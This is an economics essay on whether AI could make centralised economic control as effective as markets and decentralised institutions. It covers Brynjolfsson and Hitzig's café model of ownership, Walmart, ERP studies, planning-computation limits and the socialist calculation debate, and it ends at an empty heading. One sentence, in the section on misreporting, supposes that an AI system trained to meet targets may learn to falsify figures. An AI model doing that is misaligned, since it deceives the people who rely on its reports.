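Countries tend to democratise in waves, so a study of 122 democratisations has fewer than 122 separate tests. Brookings' *Is Democracy in Decline?* presents these waves as following the fortunes of the great powers. The number of democracies doubled after the First World War, but by 1939 fascism and military rule had wiped out the gains of the previous forty years. After 1945 the United States imposed democracy on several countries it occupied. When communism collapsed, central European countries knew that NATO and the European Union would not admit them without democratic credentials.

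Poland's growth after 1989 is therefore difficult to interpret. Within a few years, Poland gained elections, markets, access to rich customers and protection from Russia, and its neighbours gained most of the same things at about the same time. It would be a mistake to count each country as an independent success for elections. *Using Multiple Outcomes to Adjust Standard Errors for Spatial Correlation* (2025) notes that Acemoglu and colleagues calculated the uncertainty in their estimates by grouping the data by country. This allows for links between one year and the next in Poland, but not between Poland and Hungary.

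One regional boom does not explain the gain that Acemoglu and colleagues found. When they treated the years around the Soviet collapse separately for the countries concerned, the estimate rose slightly to 25 per cent. When they compared countries only with others in the same region that had started with the same kind of regime, it was 17 per cent.

Comparing countries within a region cannot control for conditions that applied to the whole world. Throughout the period these studies cover, democracies had the richest markets and the strongest alliance, so a country that became more like them may have gained partly because they rewarded it with trade, loans and protection. Gat makes this point about the years since 1945, when smaller capitalist countries had no successful authoritarian great power to imitate or turn to for help. If the leading power had been a dictatorship, democratising might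 have cost a country money.

There have been even fewer contests between great powers, so Carlsmith's remark that a century of politics is a small sample applies most strongly to them. If a coin toss had decided each of Gat's three struggles, the liberal side would have had a one-in-eight chance of winning all three. The struggles also weren't independent, because the First World War helped cause the Second, and the Second left the United States and the Soviet Union facing each other across Europe.

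### What the record supports for each institution

Of liberal institutions, competitive markets have the best evidence of effectiveness. The evidence comes from countries with very different cultures and governments, and from Korea and Germany, where a border divided one people between a market economy and a planned one. Planned economies could do well at particular tasks for a time, but none has kept up with the leading market economies over the long run.

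The case for private property and the rule of law is good but less certain. Pesaran and Smith found that countries where investors were safer from having their assets seized had higher incomes, and this held up under the methods that weakened the result for democracy. But the finding comes from comparing different countries, and rich countries can also afford better courts. History offers some support. The rule of law came before universal suffrage everywhere in the West, as an essay in The American Interest points out, and Britain industrialised while most adults could not vote. But China's growth shows that investors will sometimes accept much weaker legal protection if they trust that officials want growth.

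Hardly anyone has measured a separate effect of free speech on growth. Most of the evidence is about preventing disasters, such as Sen's work on famine, or about stopping governments from falsifying figures, such as Martínez's work on night lights. These benefits can be very large without showing up in an average growth rate.

Contested elections probably raise income modestly, and they let voters remove a ruler before he does what Mobutu did. The evidence that elections help a country win wars is weak. The democracy measured by Acemoglu and colleagues combines elections, limits on the executive and some civil rights. Adopting it would bring North Korea closer to the average electoral democracy of 2010, when that group included Bangladesh and Nepal, but the researchers say it would not turn the country into South Korea.

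History therefore gives us much stronger reason to expect a planned economy to fall behind than to expect the same of a market economy without elections. Bracken's rulers could accept all the historical evidence about markets and still see no reason to hold elections.

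## How could AI make centralised control more effective?

Soviet planners could not collect most of the information needed to run an economy, and they could not have processed it in time if they had. If AI can do both, the Soviet failure is weaker evidence of what a future planner could achieve. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use a formal model of a head office and its local managers to predict that powerful AI will make firms larger on average, leave each industry with fewer dominant firms, and give local managers less to decide.

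### Two cafés and a head office

Suppose a chain has a head office and two cafés, each with its own manager. Head office and both managers can put effort into the business in ways that no contract can specify in advance. A manager might spend a day finding out what people in her street like to eat, and head office might develop a better menu. A court could not enforce a clause such as "learn the neighbourhood well", so each party decides how hard to work based on how much of the resulting income it expects to get when they bargain over it later.

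That depends on who owns the cafés. An owner can threaten to walk away and run her café alone, which strengthens her position even if she never does it. The economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed this way of thinking about firms, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig apply it with two quantities:

- The *coordination gain*, λ (lambda), is the factor by which effort becomes more valuable when head office directs both cafés together. If λ is 1.5, coordination makes a day's effort worth half as much again.
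- *Local autonomy*, α (alpha), is the share of her effort's value that a manager could get without head office. If α is 0.2, she could get a fifth of it.

A day's research might add £60 to income if the manager worked with head office and only her own café were involved. With α at 0.2, it would be worth £12 to her on her own. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that bargaining gives each party its *Shapley value*, which is the average of what it adds over all six orders in which the three could join a deal. In three of these orders, the manager joins before head office and adds only what she can achieve alone, because the two managers cannot make a deal without head office. In one she joins when only head office is there, and in two she joins last.

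If she owns her café, she gets £6 from the first three orders (half of £12) and £10 from the fourth (a sixth of £60). The last two orders give her the same amount whoever owns the cafés, so they don't affect the comparison. If head office owns both cafés, she has nothing to work with alone, so she loses the £6. But a deal between her and head office now covers both cafés, so the £10 becomes £10 × λ.

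| Owner of the cafés | What the manager gains from the day, leaving out the part that never changes |
|---|---|
| The managers | £16 |
| Head office, with λ at 1.5 | £15 |
| Head office, with λ at 2 | £20 |

She has more reason to do the research under central ownership when λ > 1 + 3α, which here means when λ is above 1.6. Head office always has more reason to make an effort when it owns the cafés, so above this threshold all three parties work harder under central ownership. Each party does too little to begin with because it keeps only part of what its effort produces, so the extra effort raises the total.

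The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a coordination gain below the threshold does not prove that the managers should own their cafés. With λ at 1.5, the managers do less research under central ownership, but head office does more work on its menus. If the menus matter more to the business, central ownership may still produce the higher total.

### What the manager can't hand over

Hayek would have objected that a café is of little use to an owner who doesn't know the customers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model therefore gives each manager an *information asset*, her local knowledge, and a café produces nothing for people who lack the knowledge that goes with it. At first they assume that this knowledge is *inalienable*, meaning that she cannot transfer it to anyone else.

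This reverses the result. Suppose head office owns both cafés but only one manager has agreed to work with it. The other café is useless because only its absent manager knows how to run it, so the coordination gain disappears from this part of the bargain. The manager's day of research then brings her £10 instead of the £16 she would get as an owner. Head office has the same incentives either way, so the total is higher when the managers own the cafés, however large λ is.

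Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI makes local knowledge transferable. Software can turn paper records into searchable data. It can learn know-how from records of skilled people at work, such as transcripts of their conversations or recordings of where they look. It can also find patterns that nobody knew about, such as signs of fraud in millions of payments. They give the example of a shopkeeper who once knew better than any distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream. Walmart's analysts in Bentonville, Arkansas, can now learn such preferences from the company's till data.

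A study of customer-support staff by Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond suggests how AI can centralise tacit knowledge. Software trained on past conversations proposed replies, and the least experienced staff improved most, apparently because the software passed on what the best staff did. The best staff never had to explain their methods, and their employer could now use their knowledge without them. But staff could ignore the suggestions, so they still decided how to reply even though the employer's system held that knowledge.

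Once the knowledge can be transferred, head office can acquire it together with the café, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again. In this part of the argument, AI removes the obstacle that had made the value of coordination irrelevant, but it doesn't make coordination more valuable. So a company that owned two launderettes with different customers and suppliers might still gain very little by directing them together, even if it knew everything their managers knew.

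### Ten cafés, and a head office that can handle two

Knowing everything is not much use to a head office that can't work through it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore extend the model to *N* cafés, of which head office can handle only *K*, and assume that it gets the coordination gain only from those. If all the managers are alike, central ownership is better when

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1) / (N − 1)).

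With ten cafés and α at 0.2, the second part of the formula comes to about 1.24. The rest depends on how many cafés head office can handle.

| Cafés head office can handle | λ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.24 |

A head office that can handle only two cafés meets the condition only if coordination makes effort more than six times as valuable. If it can handle all ten, an increase of a quarter is enough. If coordination doubles the value of effort, better software could enable head office to meet the condition by raising its capacity from six cafés to seven, even if nothing about the cafés changed. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership might be worthwhile even if head office can handle fewer than seven.

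The formula compares owning all ten cafés with owning none. It would make more sense for a real chain to own the two it can handle and leave the other eight to their managers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's slides for a September 2025 workshop describe a gradual version, in which more knowledge moves to the centre as *K* rises. A firm would then centralise a little at a time, and an outsider might not notice an important change.

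They also assume that the coordination gain from many cafés depends on central ownership. Real franchisees own their businesses and agree by contract to use the chain's menu, suppliers and ordering software. If owners can get most of the benefits of coordination this way, central ownership adds less, and λ would have to be higher to justify it.

As evidence that *K* is growing, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention that language models in 2025 could take in several hundred to a couple of thousand pages at once, and could look up facts in far larger collections. But reading about ten cafés is easier than running them well. They also describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic let one of its models make the main decisions for a small shop. The model made some very bad choices, and the shop didn't make a profit. This suggests that being able to read a lot was not enough to run a shop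 well in 2025. It is weaker evidence that AI can't run a shop now, because models have improved a great deal since then.

### Who gets the surplus?

The model measures *joint surplus*, which is the total income of head office and the managers minus the cost of their effort. This is very different from the effectiveness of a society, and it leaves out how the parties divide the money. An earlier example in *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (Brynjolfsson and Benzell, 2018) shows how much that division can matter.

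A wholesaler supplies the goods and a retailer knows the local customers. At first each needs the other, so they split the revenue equally. Then sensors and forecasting software give the wholesaler everything the retailer knows. The wholesaler can now specify exactly how much work it wants from her, and it pays her just enough to make the work worth doing. Scaled so that the shop starts with £160,000 of revenue, the example gives these figures:

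| | Retailer alone knows the customers | Wholesaler knows them too |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | £160,000 | £320,000 |
| Total surplus after the cost of effort | £120,000 | £160,000 |
| Wholesaler's surplus | £60,000 | £160,000 |
| Retailer's surplus | £60,000 | £0 |

The total surplus rises by a third, but the retailer loses her entire share. She is still paid £80,000 but works twice as hard for it. Her labour is as necessary as ever, but she has lost her bargaining power because it came from what she knew. This complicates the hope that workers could still bargain in an efficiently planned economy as long as rulers needed them. Nurses and soldiers could still refuse to work, but people whose influence depended on knowing something their superiors didn't would lose that influence before any machine replaced them.

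Another limit of the Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model is that λ can't fall below 1, so central direction never makes things worse in the model. In practice, it can do harm by coordinating everyone on a bad decision. If a head office orders every café to promote hot soup during a heatwave, the cafés will do worse than they would have without the order.

The processing limit helps explain why AI matters so much to arguments about planning. Suppose we applied the formula to a country with a million workplaces, a larger case than it was designed for. If the ministry could handle 10,000 of them and α was 0.2, λ would have to exceed 120. If it could handle all of them, λ would only have to exceed 1.2. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not measure λ or α even for a single firm, so nobody can use their formula to tell how close any economy is to the threshold.

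### Cookies and satellites

Their predictions about firms are easier to check. The earliest case they discuss is Mrs. Fields Cookies, an American chain that built a computer system in the 1980s to run its shops from headquarters. The system used forecasts of customer numbers to schedule when staff mixed dough and handed out free samples, and to choose which varieties they baked. Co-founder Debbi Fields said, "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan".

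That is a clear example of head office taking decisions away from local managers without anything like modern AI. It was also an easy case, because a cookie shop sells a few products to passers-by and yesterday's sales are a good guide to today's. The company was in financial difficulty by the end of the decade, so the system may have run the shops well without making the business a success.

Walmart did something similar on a much larger scale. In 1987 it connected its shops to headquarters by satellite, so managers there could see each product's sales as they happened. By 1991 its Retail Link system was generating orders for each shop automatically and sharing sales data with suppliers. The company later became the world's largest retailer, which makes it much better evidence than Mrs. Fields that central decisions can be profitable. But low wages, huge shops and hard bargaining with suppliers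 also contributed, and we can't tell from this case alone how much.

Walmart's growth also took decisions about what to stock away from people it never employed, the owners of local shops. Brynjolfsson and Benzell describe the case of Independence, Iowa. In 1985, the new Walmart's first full year there, it sold $10 million of goods, but retail sales in the whole town rose by only $2.1 million. Most of its sales had evidently come at the expense of other shops. About a dozen local businesses closed over the next four years, leaving people at Walmart's headquarters in Bentonville to choose much of what the town could buy.

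### What a market share leaves out

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's other evidence is mostly about *concentration*, the share of a market that its largest firms hold. The four largest American retailers had less than 15 per cent of retail sales in the 1970s and have over 40 per cent now. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees received more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. Across the private sector, the share of the four largest firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s.

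These figures fit the predictions that firms will grow and industries will concentrate. They are much weaker evidence that decisions have moved to the centre, because we can't tell from a firm's market share who makes its decisions. A private-equity investor might buy fifty opticians' shops to save on rent and insurance, and let each optician run her shop as before. Purchases that add a small company to a larger group rose from 43 per cent of private-equity buyouts in 2002 to almost 72 per cent in 2020.

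National figures can also mislead about competition. Suppose ten towns each have one independent grocer, and all ten grocers close after two chains open a shop in every town. The number of firms nationally falls from ten to two, but shoppers in each town can now choose between two shops instead of one. Something similar may explain the American figures, because Dominic Smith and Sergio Ocampo found that most of the rise in national retail concentration since 1990 came from retailers expanding into new areas.

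The statistics can also understate centralisation. The owner of a single franchised sandwich shop counts as a small business, even if the franchisor decides nearly everything she sells. A street full of franchises could look decentralised even though a few franchisors made most of the decisions.

Timing is a further problem, because cars, motorways and national advertising helped large shops before computers did. Brynjolfsson and Benzell report that small family retailers' share of American sales fell from 70 per cent in 1948 to 39 per cent in 1997. On a slightly different count, single-shop firms were already down to about half of retail by 1977, ten years before Walmart's satellite network. Studies of individual firms are more useful. Brynjolfsson, Wang Jin and Xiupeng Wang found that firms that invest more in information technology grow larger, mainly in sales rather than in staff, though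 this may partly be because successful firms can afford better computers.

In a study of up to 949 manufacturing plants in the United States and seven European countries, bigger firms and multinationals tended to leave more decisions to their plant managers (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2010, *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*). If that is true of other industries, an economy could become more concentrated while its local managers gained authority.

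### Ambassadors and nurses

Bloom and colleagues argued that computers can either centralise or decentralise decisions, depending on the technology. A century ago, an ambassador in a distant country might have had to decide on war or peace because he couldn't consult his government in time. Faster communication made him more like a spokesman. Bloom and colleagues point out that, over the same period, better access to medical information let nurses diagnose many complaints that once needed a doctor.

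In their theory, which builds on earlier work by Garicano, a hierarchy is a way of dealing with problems. A manager can either learn to solve a problem himself or ask someone above him. Suppose a plant manager meets one kind of problem 30 times a year and another 10 times. Staying informed enough to solve each kind costs £2,000 a year, and each call to head office costs £100. He learns to solve the common problem, because asking about it would cost £3,000, and refers the rare one to head office for £1,000.

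Software that cuts the cost of staying informed to £800 makes it worth his while to deal with both problems himself, so cheaper information moves decisions down the hierarchy. Cheaper communication moves them up, because if a better phone line cuts the cost of a call to £50, referring even the common problem costs only £1,500.

In 2006, interviewers asked plant managers how much they could invest without permission, and who decided on hiring, new products and marketing. The researchers combined the answers with data on each firm's software, most importantly *enterprise resource planning* (ERP), which brings a firm's records of production, stock, orders and finance into one system. Plant managers had more autonomy where firms used ERP and less where firms had internal data networks. Workers on the factory floor had more autonomy where firms used software for design and manufacturing.

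The differences were small. ERP was associated with an increase in managers' autonomy of about 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move a typical plant from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Networks were associated with a decrease of about 0.11, so the two would nearly cancel out in a firm that had both.

Bloom and colleagues checked whether the technology was the cause by using differences in adoption that had little to do with how firms were organised. Firms near Walldorf, the German town where the ERP company SAP began, were more likely to use ERP, and firms in countries with expensive telephone lines were less likely to have networks. The estimated effects kept the same direction but became more than ten times as large, reaching two or three standard deviations in one version. It is hard to believe that a data network would turn an average plant into one of the most centralised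 in eight countries, so their evidence on the direction of the effects is more convincing than their estimates of the size.

The evidence on ERP makes the Walmart case look less typical. Like Walmart's system, ERP gives headquarters a detailed view of what is happening elsewhere. In a separate survey of 431 IT managers, about three-quarters said it probably gave top managers more and better information. But firms with ERP left slightly more decisions to their plant managers, rather than using that information to take more decisions at headquarters.

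Language models could make decisions more centralised or more local. A café manager can use one to understand a lease or forecast demand, tasks she might once have asked head office to do, and head office can use one to read a daily report from every café. The first use makes her more like the nurse, and the second makes her more like the ambassador. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model focuses on the second, though they also discuss forces that favour local decisions.

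### Firms in a slump

Whether centralised or decentralised control works better may depend on how fast conditions are changing. *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) compares two views of economic downturns. On the "localist" view, local knowledge becomes more valuable because conditions change so quickly. On the "centralist" view, firms need a strong head office to close plants and cut jobs, because local managers will be reluctant to do so.

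The data covered firms in ten rich countries and individual workplaces in the United States. In the sectors hit hardest by the crisis after 2008, firms that had delegated more power before the crisis did better than centralised ones. Measures of turbulence, such as how quickly products came and went, also supported the localist view. In the café model, such turbulence would mean that head office's knowledge of each street was soon out of date.

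The study is useful because it measures how well firms performed, which cannot be learned from counting who decides what. But firms that trust their plant managers may also have better managers, which might be why they survived. Aghion and colleagues accept that decentralisation is the wrong choice in many environments. In a 2017 draft, they also estimated that differences in how firms were organised explained about 15 per cent of the differences in countries' growth after the crisis. The abstract of the published version no longer includes this figure, and it would be risky to rely on it heavily.

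All these firms faced the crisis without modern AI. A head office that received fresh data every hour and could analyse it immediately might have lost less by centralising. But in the first month of a crash, a forecasting system trained on ten calm years of data could give wrong forecasts with high confidence to every branch at once.

### What happens when firms adopt AI?

The most direct test would be to follow firms as they adopt AI and record whether their local managers lose authority. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list this among the questions for further research. Several studies from 2026 examine closely related questions but do not answer this one.

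Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *More than just plug and play*, used a British government survey to identify firms that had adopted AI by 2023, and compared them with firms that considered it relevant to their business but had not tried it. Among firms with more than one site, the AI users were less centralised.

| Firms with several sites | AI users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Only headquarters decides on hiring | 38.4% | 45.5% |
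| Only headquarters decides on new products | 56.1% | 62.8% |
| Sites need approval to invest more than £1,000 | 54.4% | 55.6% |

The difference in investment decisions is too small to mean much, but the link with product decisions remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for how well the firms were managed. They suggest that people close to the work are better at seeing where AI would help. This explains who adopts AI, but not what happens afterwards. A decentralised firm might be the first to buy AI and then use it to centralise.

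Of the management practices they measured, careful monitoring, such as tracking performance against targets, was the best predictor of AI adoption. This finding could support either outcome. Headquarters can use good measurements to give detailed orders, or to delegate with more confidence because it will soon find out if a local manager is doing badly. Only about 9 per cent of the firms were using AI in 2023, so later adopters may behave differently.

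In the United States, AI has spread fastest at the top of organisations. Makridis, in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, analysed surveys of more than 30,000 employees between 2023 and early 2026. The share who used AI frequently rose from under 10 per cent to over 27 per cent. By early 2026 it was just over 40 per cent among senior leaders and just over 20 per cent among employees who managed nobody. If AI increases how much a person can process, the centre has so far gained more of that extra capacity. But greater use of AI by leaders does not necessarily centralise decisions, since a director might use it only to polish her speeches.

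*How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT in established companies, cites evidence that intensive use expands the range of tasks workers perform and shifts their work towards checking what the AI produces. But doing a wider range of tasks doesn't necessarily give workers more authority. An analyst might write code, design charts and draft reports for the first time, yet have no more say over what the company does with them. The study also explains why theories like Garicano's predict that making knowledge easier to acquire will change where firms keep their experts.

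The case for centralisation relies more on theory. *Artificial Intelligence and Job Design* (2026) argues on conceptual grounds that firms built around AI will tend to stay centralised, with a small core of specialists and many employees whose work becomes standardised. It calls this "digital Taylorism", after Frederick Taylor, the engineer who broke factory jobs into steps that managers could time. The description fits some warehouses and call centres well, but the paper does not measure how common the pattern is.

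Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's own evidence on new firms is also ambiguous. Their slides list start-ups built around AI as an example of centralised organisation. They quote a founder of Gamma, which makes presentation software, describing a product manager who needed better data and built a system for analysing it himself instead of asking a specialist team. The company needs fewer departments and fewer people, but its employees seem to decide more for themselves.

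Whether AI gives people more authority depends partly on rules a firm can choose. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) argues that access to expert knowledge flattens a hierarchy only if the firm also redistributes the right to decide. Two cafés using identical AI software could differ in whether its recommendations go to the worker or to her supervisor, whether she can act on them without permission, and what happens when she disagrees with them. Researchers could check each of these differences.

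The same paper gives a reason a head office might hesitate to let AI make decisions even when the AI is more accurate than the manager. If the manager knows that the software will decide, she has less reason to develop her own judgement. A contract can't specify the effort this takes, and head office may need her judgement when the software's forecast is wrong.

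## Why might AI leave decentralised institutions ahead?

In the café model, AI passes the managers' knowledge to head office. Goldfarb argues in his comment that it could equally pass head office's knowledge to the managers. A franchise's head office staff know a lot about marketing and supply chains, while the franchise manual already describes much of what a local manager does. If AI learned what the best people at head office know, a café owner could forecast demand and manage her stock as well as a large company does, and might no longer need the chain.

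In the earlier example, leaving out the part that never changes, a day's research was worth £16 to a manager who owned her café. It was worth £20 to her if head office owned the café and coordination doubled the value of effort. Suppose AI raises the share of that value she could get without head office from a fifth to three-fifths. The day is then worth £28 to her as an owner, but still £20 under head office.

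Goldfarb cites a 2025 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it on an innovation challenge. But the participants worked for Procter & Gamble, and an employer might respond by running smaller teams without giving anyone more authority. Online platforms are a better example of what Goldfarb has in mind. Shopify gives small sellers tools for payments, logistics and sales analysis, but the sellers still decide what to sell and at what price.

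Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow outward, but reply that the centre will still do better where decisions strongly affect one another. For example, an airline gate manager who holds a flight for twenty late passengers may make two hundred others miss their connections. They add that a centre needs fewer lines of communication. If 50 sites each deal only with headquarters, there are 50 links, but if every site deals with every other, there are 2,450, counting each direction separately.

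That second point weakens as AI improves. If software could handle all 2,450 conversations for a few pence each, the number of links would hardly matter, although someone would still have to enforce the sites' agreements. The outcome probably differs between airlines and cafés, and between kinds of AI. In the economic model from *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023), AI's effects depend crucially on how well it solves problems and how far it can work on its own.

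### Who supplies the AI?

Goldfarb's argument depends on powerful AI reaching many people. He thinks it probably will, because personal computers and mobile phones spread quickly, and 40 per cent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by late 2024. But he says several companies need to offer rival models, and that it would help if the law allowed open models, which anyone can download and run. A single supplier could charge the café owner most of what she gained from AI, just as the wholesaler, once it no longer needed the retailer's knowledge, took her surplus.

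Acemoglu doubted in his 2023 column for Project Syndicate that an AI market would stay decentralised. He thought large language models might inherently need to be highly centralised, and could easily imagine much of humanity getting its information from the same model. Control of data also makes it hard for new companies to enter the market. More companies compete at the frontier now than when he wrote, and some release open models, but few can afford to train a leading one.

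He was just as sceptical of AI-assisted planning. He argued that Stalin had enough information in the early 1930s and used it to take as much grain from Ukraine as he could, so the famine that killed five million Ukrainians was not the result of a miscalculation. This is a powerful moral objection to giving a central authority better information, but it gives no reason to think that a well-informed dictator would fall behind freer countries.

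Acemoglu concluded that governments may need to regulate AI companies to keep information decentralised, although people have usually cited Hayek against regulation. Goldfarb gives governments a reason to centralise access to AI instead, warning that widely available AI could make it easier to launch cyberattacks and build advanced weapons. If that danger grows, a government might let only a few trusted organisations use the best models, leaving the café owner with a weaker one.

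### Knowledge that doesn't exist yet

In *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, Boettke and Candela (2023) give the Austrian school's answer to AI planning. They argue that better computation cannot replace the process of discovery that market competition sets off.

Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* illustrates this with the Walkman. Sony's co-founder Akio Morita launched it in 1979, although the company's surveys had consistently found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. People came to want one partly because it existed, so more data about their stated wishes would not have helped.

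The example supports markets less clearly than the essay suggests. Morita was Sony's chairman and overruled his colleagues, so the launch was a top-down decision. But Sony could risk its own money without asking a ministry, customers were free not to buy, and another company could have tried if Sony had refused.

Suppose ten firms each try a different design, and each design independently has a one-in-ten chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. A ministry that built only the design its AI rated highest would need that design to succeed about 65 per cent of the time to do as well. It could fund all ten trials instead, but it would be paying for nine designs that its AI had rated lower.

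Private firms could lose this advantage too. If all ten consulted the same AI model and built the design it recommended, they would be testing only one design. Acemoglu's worry about a single dominant model therefore applies to innovation as well as to politics.

The Cosmos Institute essay's argument about tacit knowledge is weaker. It describes a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. She reacts to his posture and the rhythm of his speech all at once and couldn't list the cues. The essay concedes that people used to say much the same about driving, which machines can now do, but holds that interpreting human intentions is a different kind of task. One reader replied that predictions about what AI will struggle with have a poor record over the past decade.

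A better point in the essay is that somebody has to decide what to record. A bank that keeps the transcript and the repayment history but not the handshake has already judged what matters. Even so, the bank only needs software that predicts repayment more accurately than the manager does, whether or not it perceives what the manager perceives. The bank can measure that accuracy.

The essay allows that a future system might overcome all these objections, but puts the burden of proof on those who expect such a system. This seems right for proposals to abolish prices, because an entrepreneur who bets wrong loses his own capital, while a country that dismantled its markets might be unable to rebuild them. But centralisation can increase without anyone abolishing prices. The reader who distrusted predictions about AI's limits accepted that the essay's arguments rule out a completely planned economy,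 but pointed out that they leave room for a society far more centralised than ours. He compared a human body with an ant colony. Neither has a planner that directs every part, but information is much more centralised in the body.

In *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*, the philosophers of economics Dapprich and Greenwood argue, in reply to Boettke and Candela, that advances in technology do affect whether socialist planning is feasible.

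### The professor who asks for a small class

Fernández-Villaverde (2020), in *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people will mislead a planner no matter how powerful its computers are. His example is his own department, economics at the University of Pennsylvania. Each year about 32 professors say which courses they want to teach and when, and somebody with a spreadsheet can find the best timetable in a couple of hours.

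A professor's request may not show what he would be willing to teach. A good teacher might not much mind taking a large class on a new subject, but he asks for a small class on an old one because he gets nothing for the extra work. If the university could pay him a bonus, both he and the students would be better off.

A department could ask everyone to name a price for teaching a large class and give it to whoever asks for the least. Suppose one lecturer would take the class for £2,000 and believes that the next most willing colleague would want £6,000, so he asks for £5,900. If she asks for £5,000, she gets the class even though she minds teaching it more than he does.

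Economists' remedy is to give the class to the lowest bidder but pay him the second-lowest bid. His pay would then depend on his colleague's bid rather than his own, so he would gain nothing by exaggerating. Fernández-Villaverde concedes that a scheme of this kind might work for a timetable, but doubts that it could be extended to harder problems, partly because colleagues deal with one another for years and can disguise their preferences from the day they arrive. Even honest bids would not show how carefully someone would prepare his lectures.

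AI could get around part of the problem by observing people instead of asking them. A ministry that tracks every lorry doesn't need a factory manager to report how many are idle. But it can't track an idea that an engineer never mentions because she would get no reward for it. Close observation also has a moral downside, which Bracken would accept and Aster would not.

Fernández-Villaverde chose a single department as his example because he thinks misreporting affects every organisation. But this also limits what the example proves, because universities and companies still plan a great deal. Misreporting makes planning worse and more expensive, but not impossible. Machines that replaced the managers would have no careers to protect, although an AI system trained to meet targets may learn to falsify the figures.

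He also warns that a plan can make the data behind it out of date, which economists call the *Lucas critique*. An airline might learn from past sales how much travellers will pay for business class. If it then gives some passengers a better chance of a free upgrade, they will pay less for a seat they might get for nothing. The airline can measure this by experiment, but a government can't easily test a national interest rate on a few towns. An AI system that accurately modelled why people buy tickets would cope better than the pattern-finding software of 2020, though it would still have little data on past economies to learn from. The United States has reliable quarterly output figures only from 1947, which gave Fernández-Villaverde 292 observations.

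### Twelve million products in a thousand places

In 1983, the Soviet Union made about 12 million distinct products. In *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012) asked how long a good modern computer would take to plan their production. He generously assumed that it could find the best plan for 12 million quantities in one second.

A useful plan also has to specify where goods should be, because a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow. With ten locations, planners have to choose 120 million quantities. For the best methods Shalizi knew, computing time grows roughly as the number of quantities to the power of 3.5, so a problem ten times as large takes about 3,200 times as long.

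| Locations | Quantities to plan | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 million | 1 second |
| 10 | 120 million | 53 minutes |
| 100 | 1.2 billion | 116 days |
| 1,000 | 12 billion | 1,000 years |

Accepting a less precise plan saves little computing time. The time depends on the logarithm of the allowed error, so allowing an error of one part in a thousand instead of one in a million only halves it. The calculation also assumes that the cost per unit doesn't fall as output rises. But a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and a runway even if it carries few people, and fixed costs like these make the best plan much harder to find.

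The thousand-year figure depends on the method of calculation, so it should not be taken literally. In 2019 the computer scientists Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song published a method in which the work grows roughly as the size of the problem to the power of 2.37. At that rate, the time in the last row of the table would be about five months. Their result is theoretical, but a case against planning that relies on the speed of known methods could fail if someone finds a faster one.

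A central planner may not need the best plan. Real markets don't find perfect plans, so the planner would only have to beat them. According to Econlib's *Socialist Fantasies*, Cottrell and Cockshott point out that a butterfly finds nectar efficiently without calculating the best route, and suggest that artificial neural networks could find good economic plans in a similar way. But the butterfly's success is weak evidence that this would work for a country, where one bad choice about steel affects thousands of factories.

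Shalizi considered a way to save time that helps explain why decentralisation is useful. If the planners divided the thousand-location problem into a thousand separate problems and ignored the connections between them, a thousand computers could solve them all in one second. But each computer would then plan only for its own territory, much as a firm does, and something like prices would have to correct the worst mismatches. Shalizi notes that the state or the workers could still own these units.

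AI may also make the economy harder to plan. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call this a "red queen" problem, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. If a million firms used AI agents that revised their products and offers every hour, the computers at Bracken's ministry would have a more complicated economy to plan each time they improved. *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) describes a related argument by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who thinks AI is especially unlikely to predict systems whose parts influence one another. The ministry could simplify its task by banning private AI agents, but it would lose whatever they might have invented.

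### Limits that the centralisers concede

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several limits to their own argument, including rare cases. AI systems learn common patterns well but have little data on unusual ones, so radiologists, for example, have had an advantage with rare diseases. A person on the spot may also notice that a customer is upset when nothing in the data looks unusual. The two expect people's advantage in such cases to shrink as AI gets better at learning from few examples.

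Delay is harder to eliminate, because no signal can travel faster than light. A radio message takes at least three minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there can't rely on instructions from Earth to avoid a rock in its path. Automated traders and military drones may have to react within milliseconds. But most economic decisions can wait a tenth of a second for an answer from the other side of the world. Where they can't, a local machine can follow instructions written by a central authority, so acting locally doesn't require giving up central control.

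Contracts would also remain incomplete in an economy run entirely by machines, because nobody can list every situation in advance. Separate AI agents might therefore need the right to decide what to do when something unforeseen happens. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig counter with some 2025 studies in which groups of AI agents often did no better than a single strong one. Those results concern particular tasks and systems, so they are weak evidence about whether one agent could run an industry.

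Finally, the law can keep decisions separate even when combining them would be cheaper. Competition authorities can block mergers, privacy rules can prevent a company from pooling its data, and licensing rules can require a human doctor or pilot. People may also prefer a human judge. These are good reasons to expect Aster to stay decentralised, but not to expect it to stay ahead. If central control were more effective, Aster would lose some effectiveness by keeping such laws for the sake of its values, and Bracken would not.

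### Which arguments survive very capable AI?

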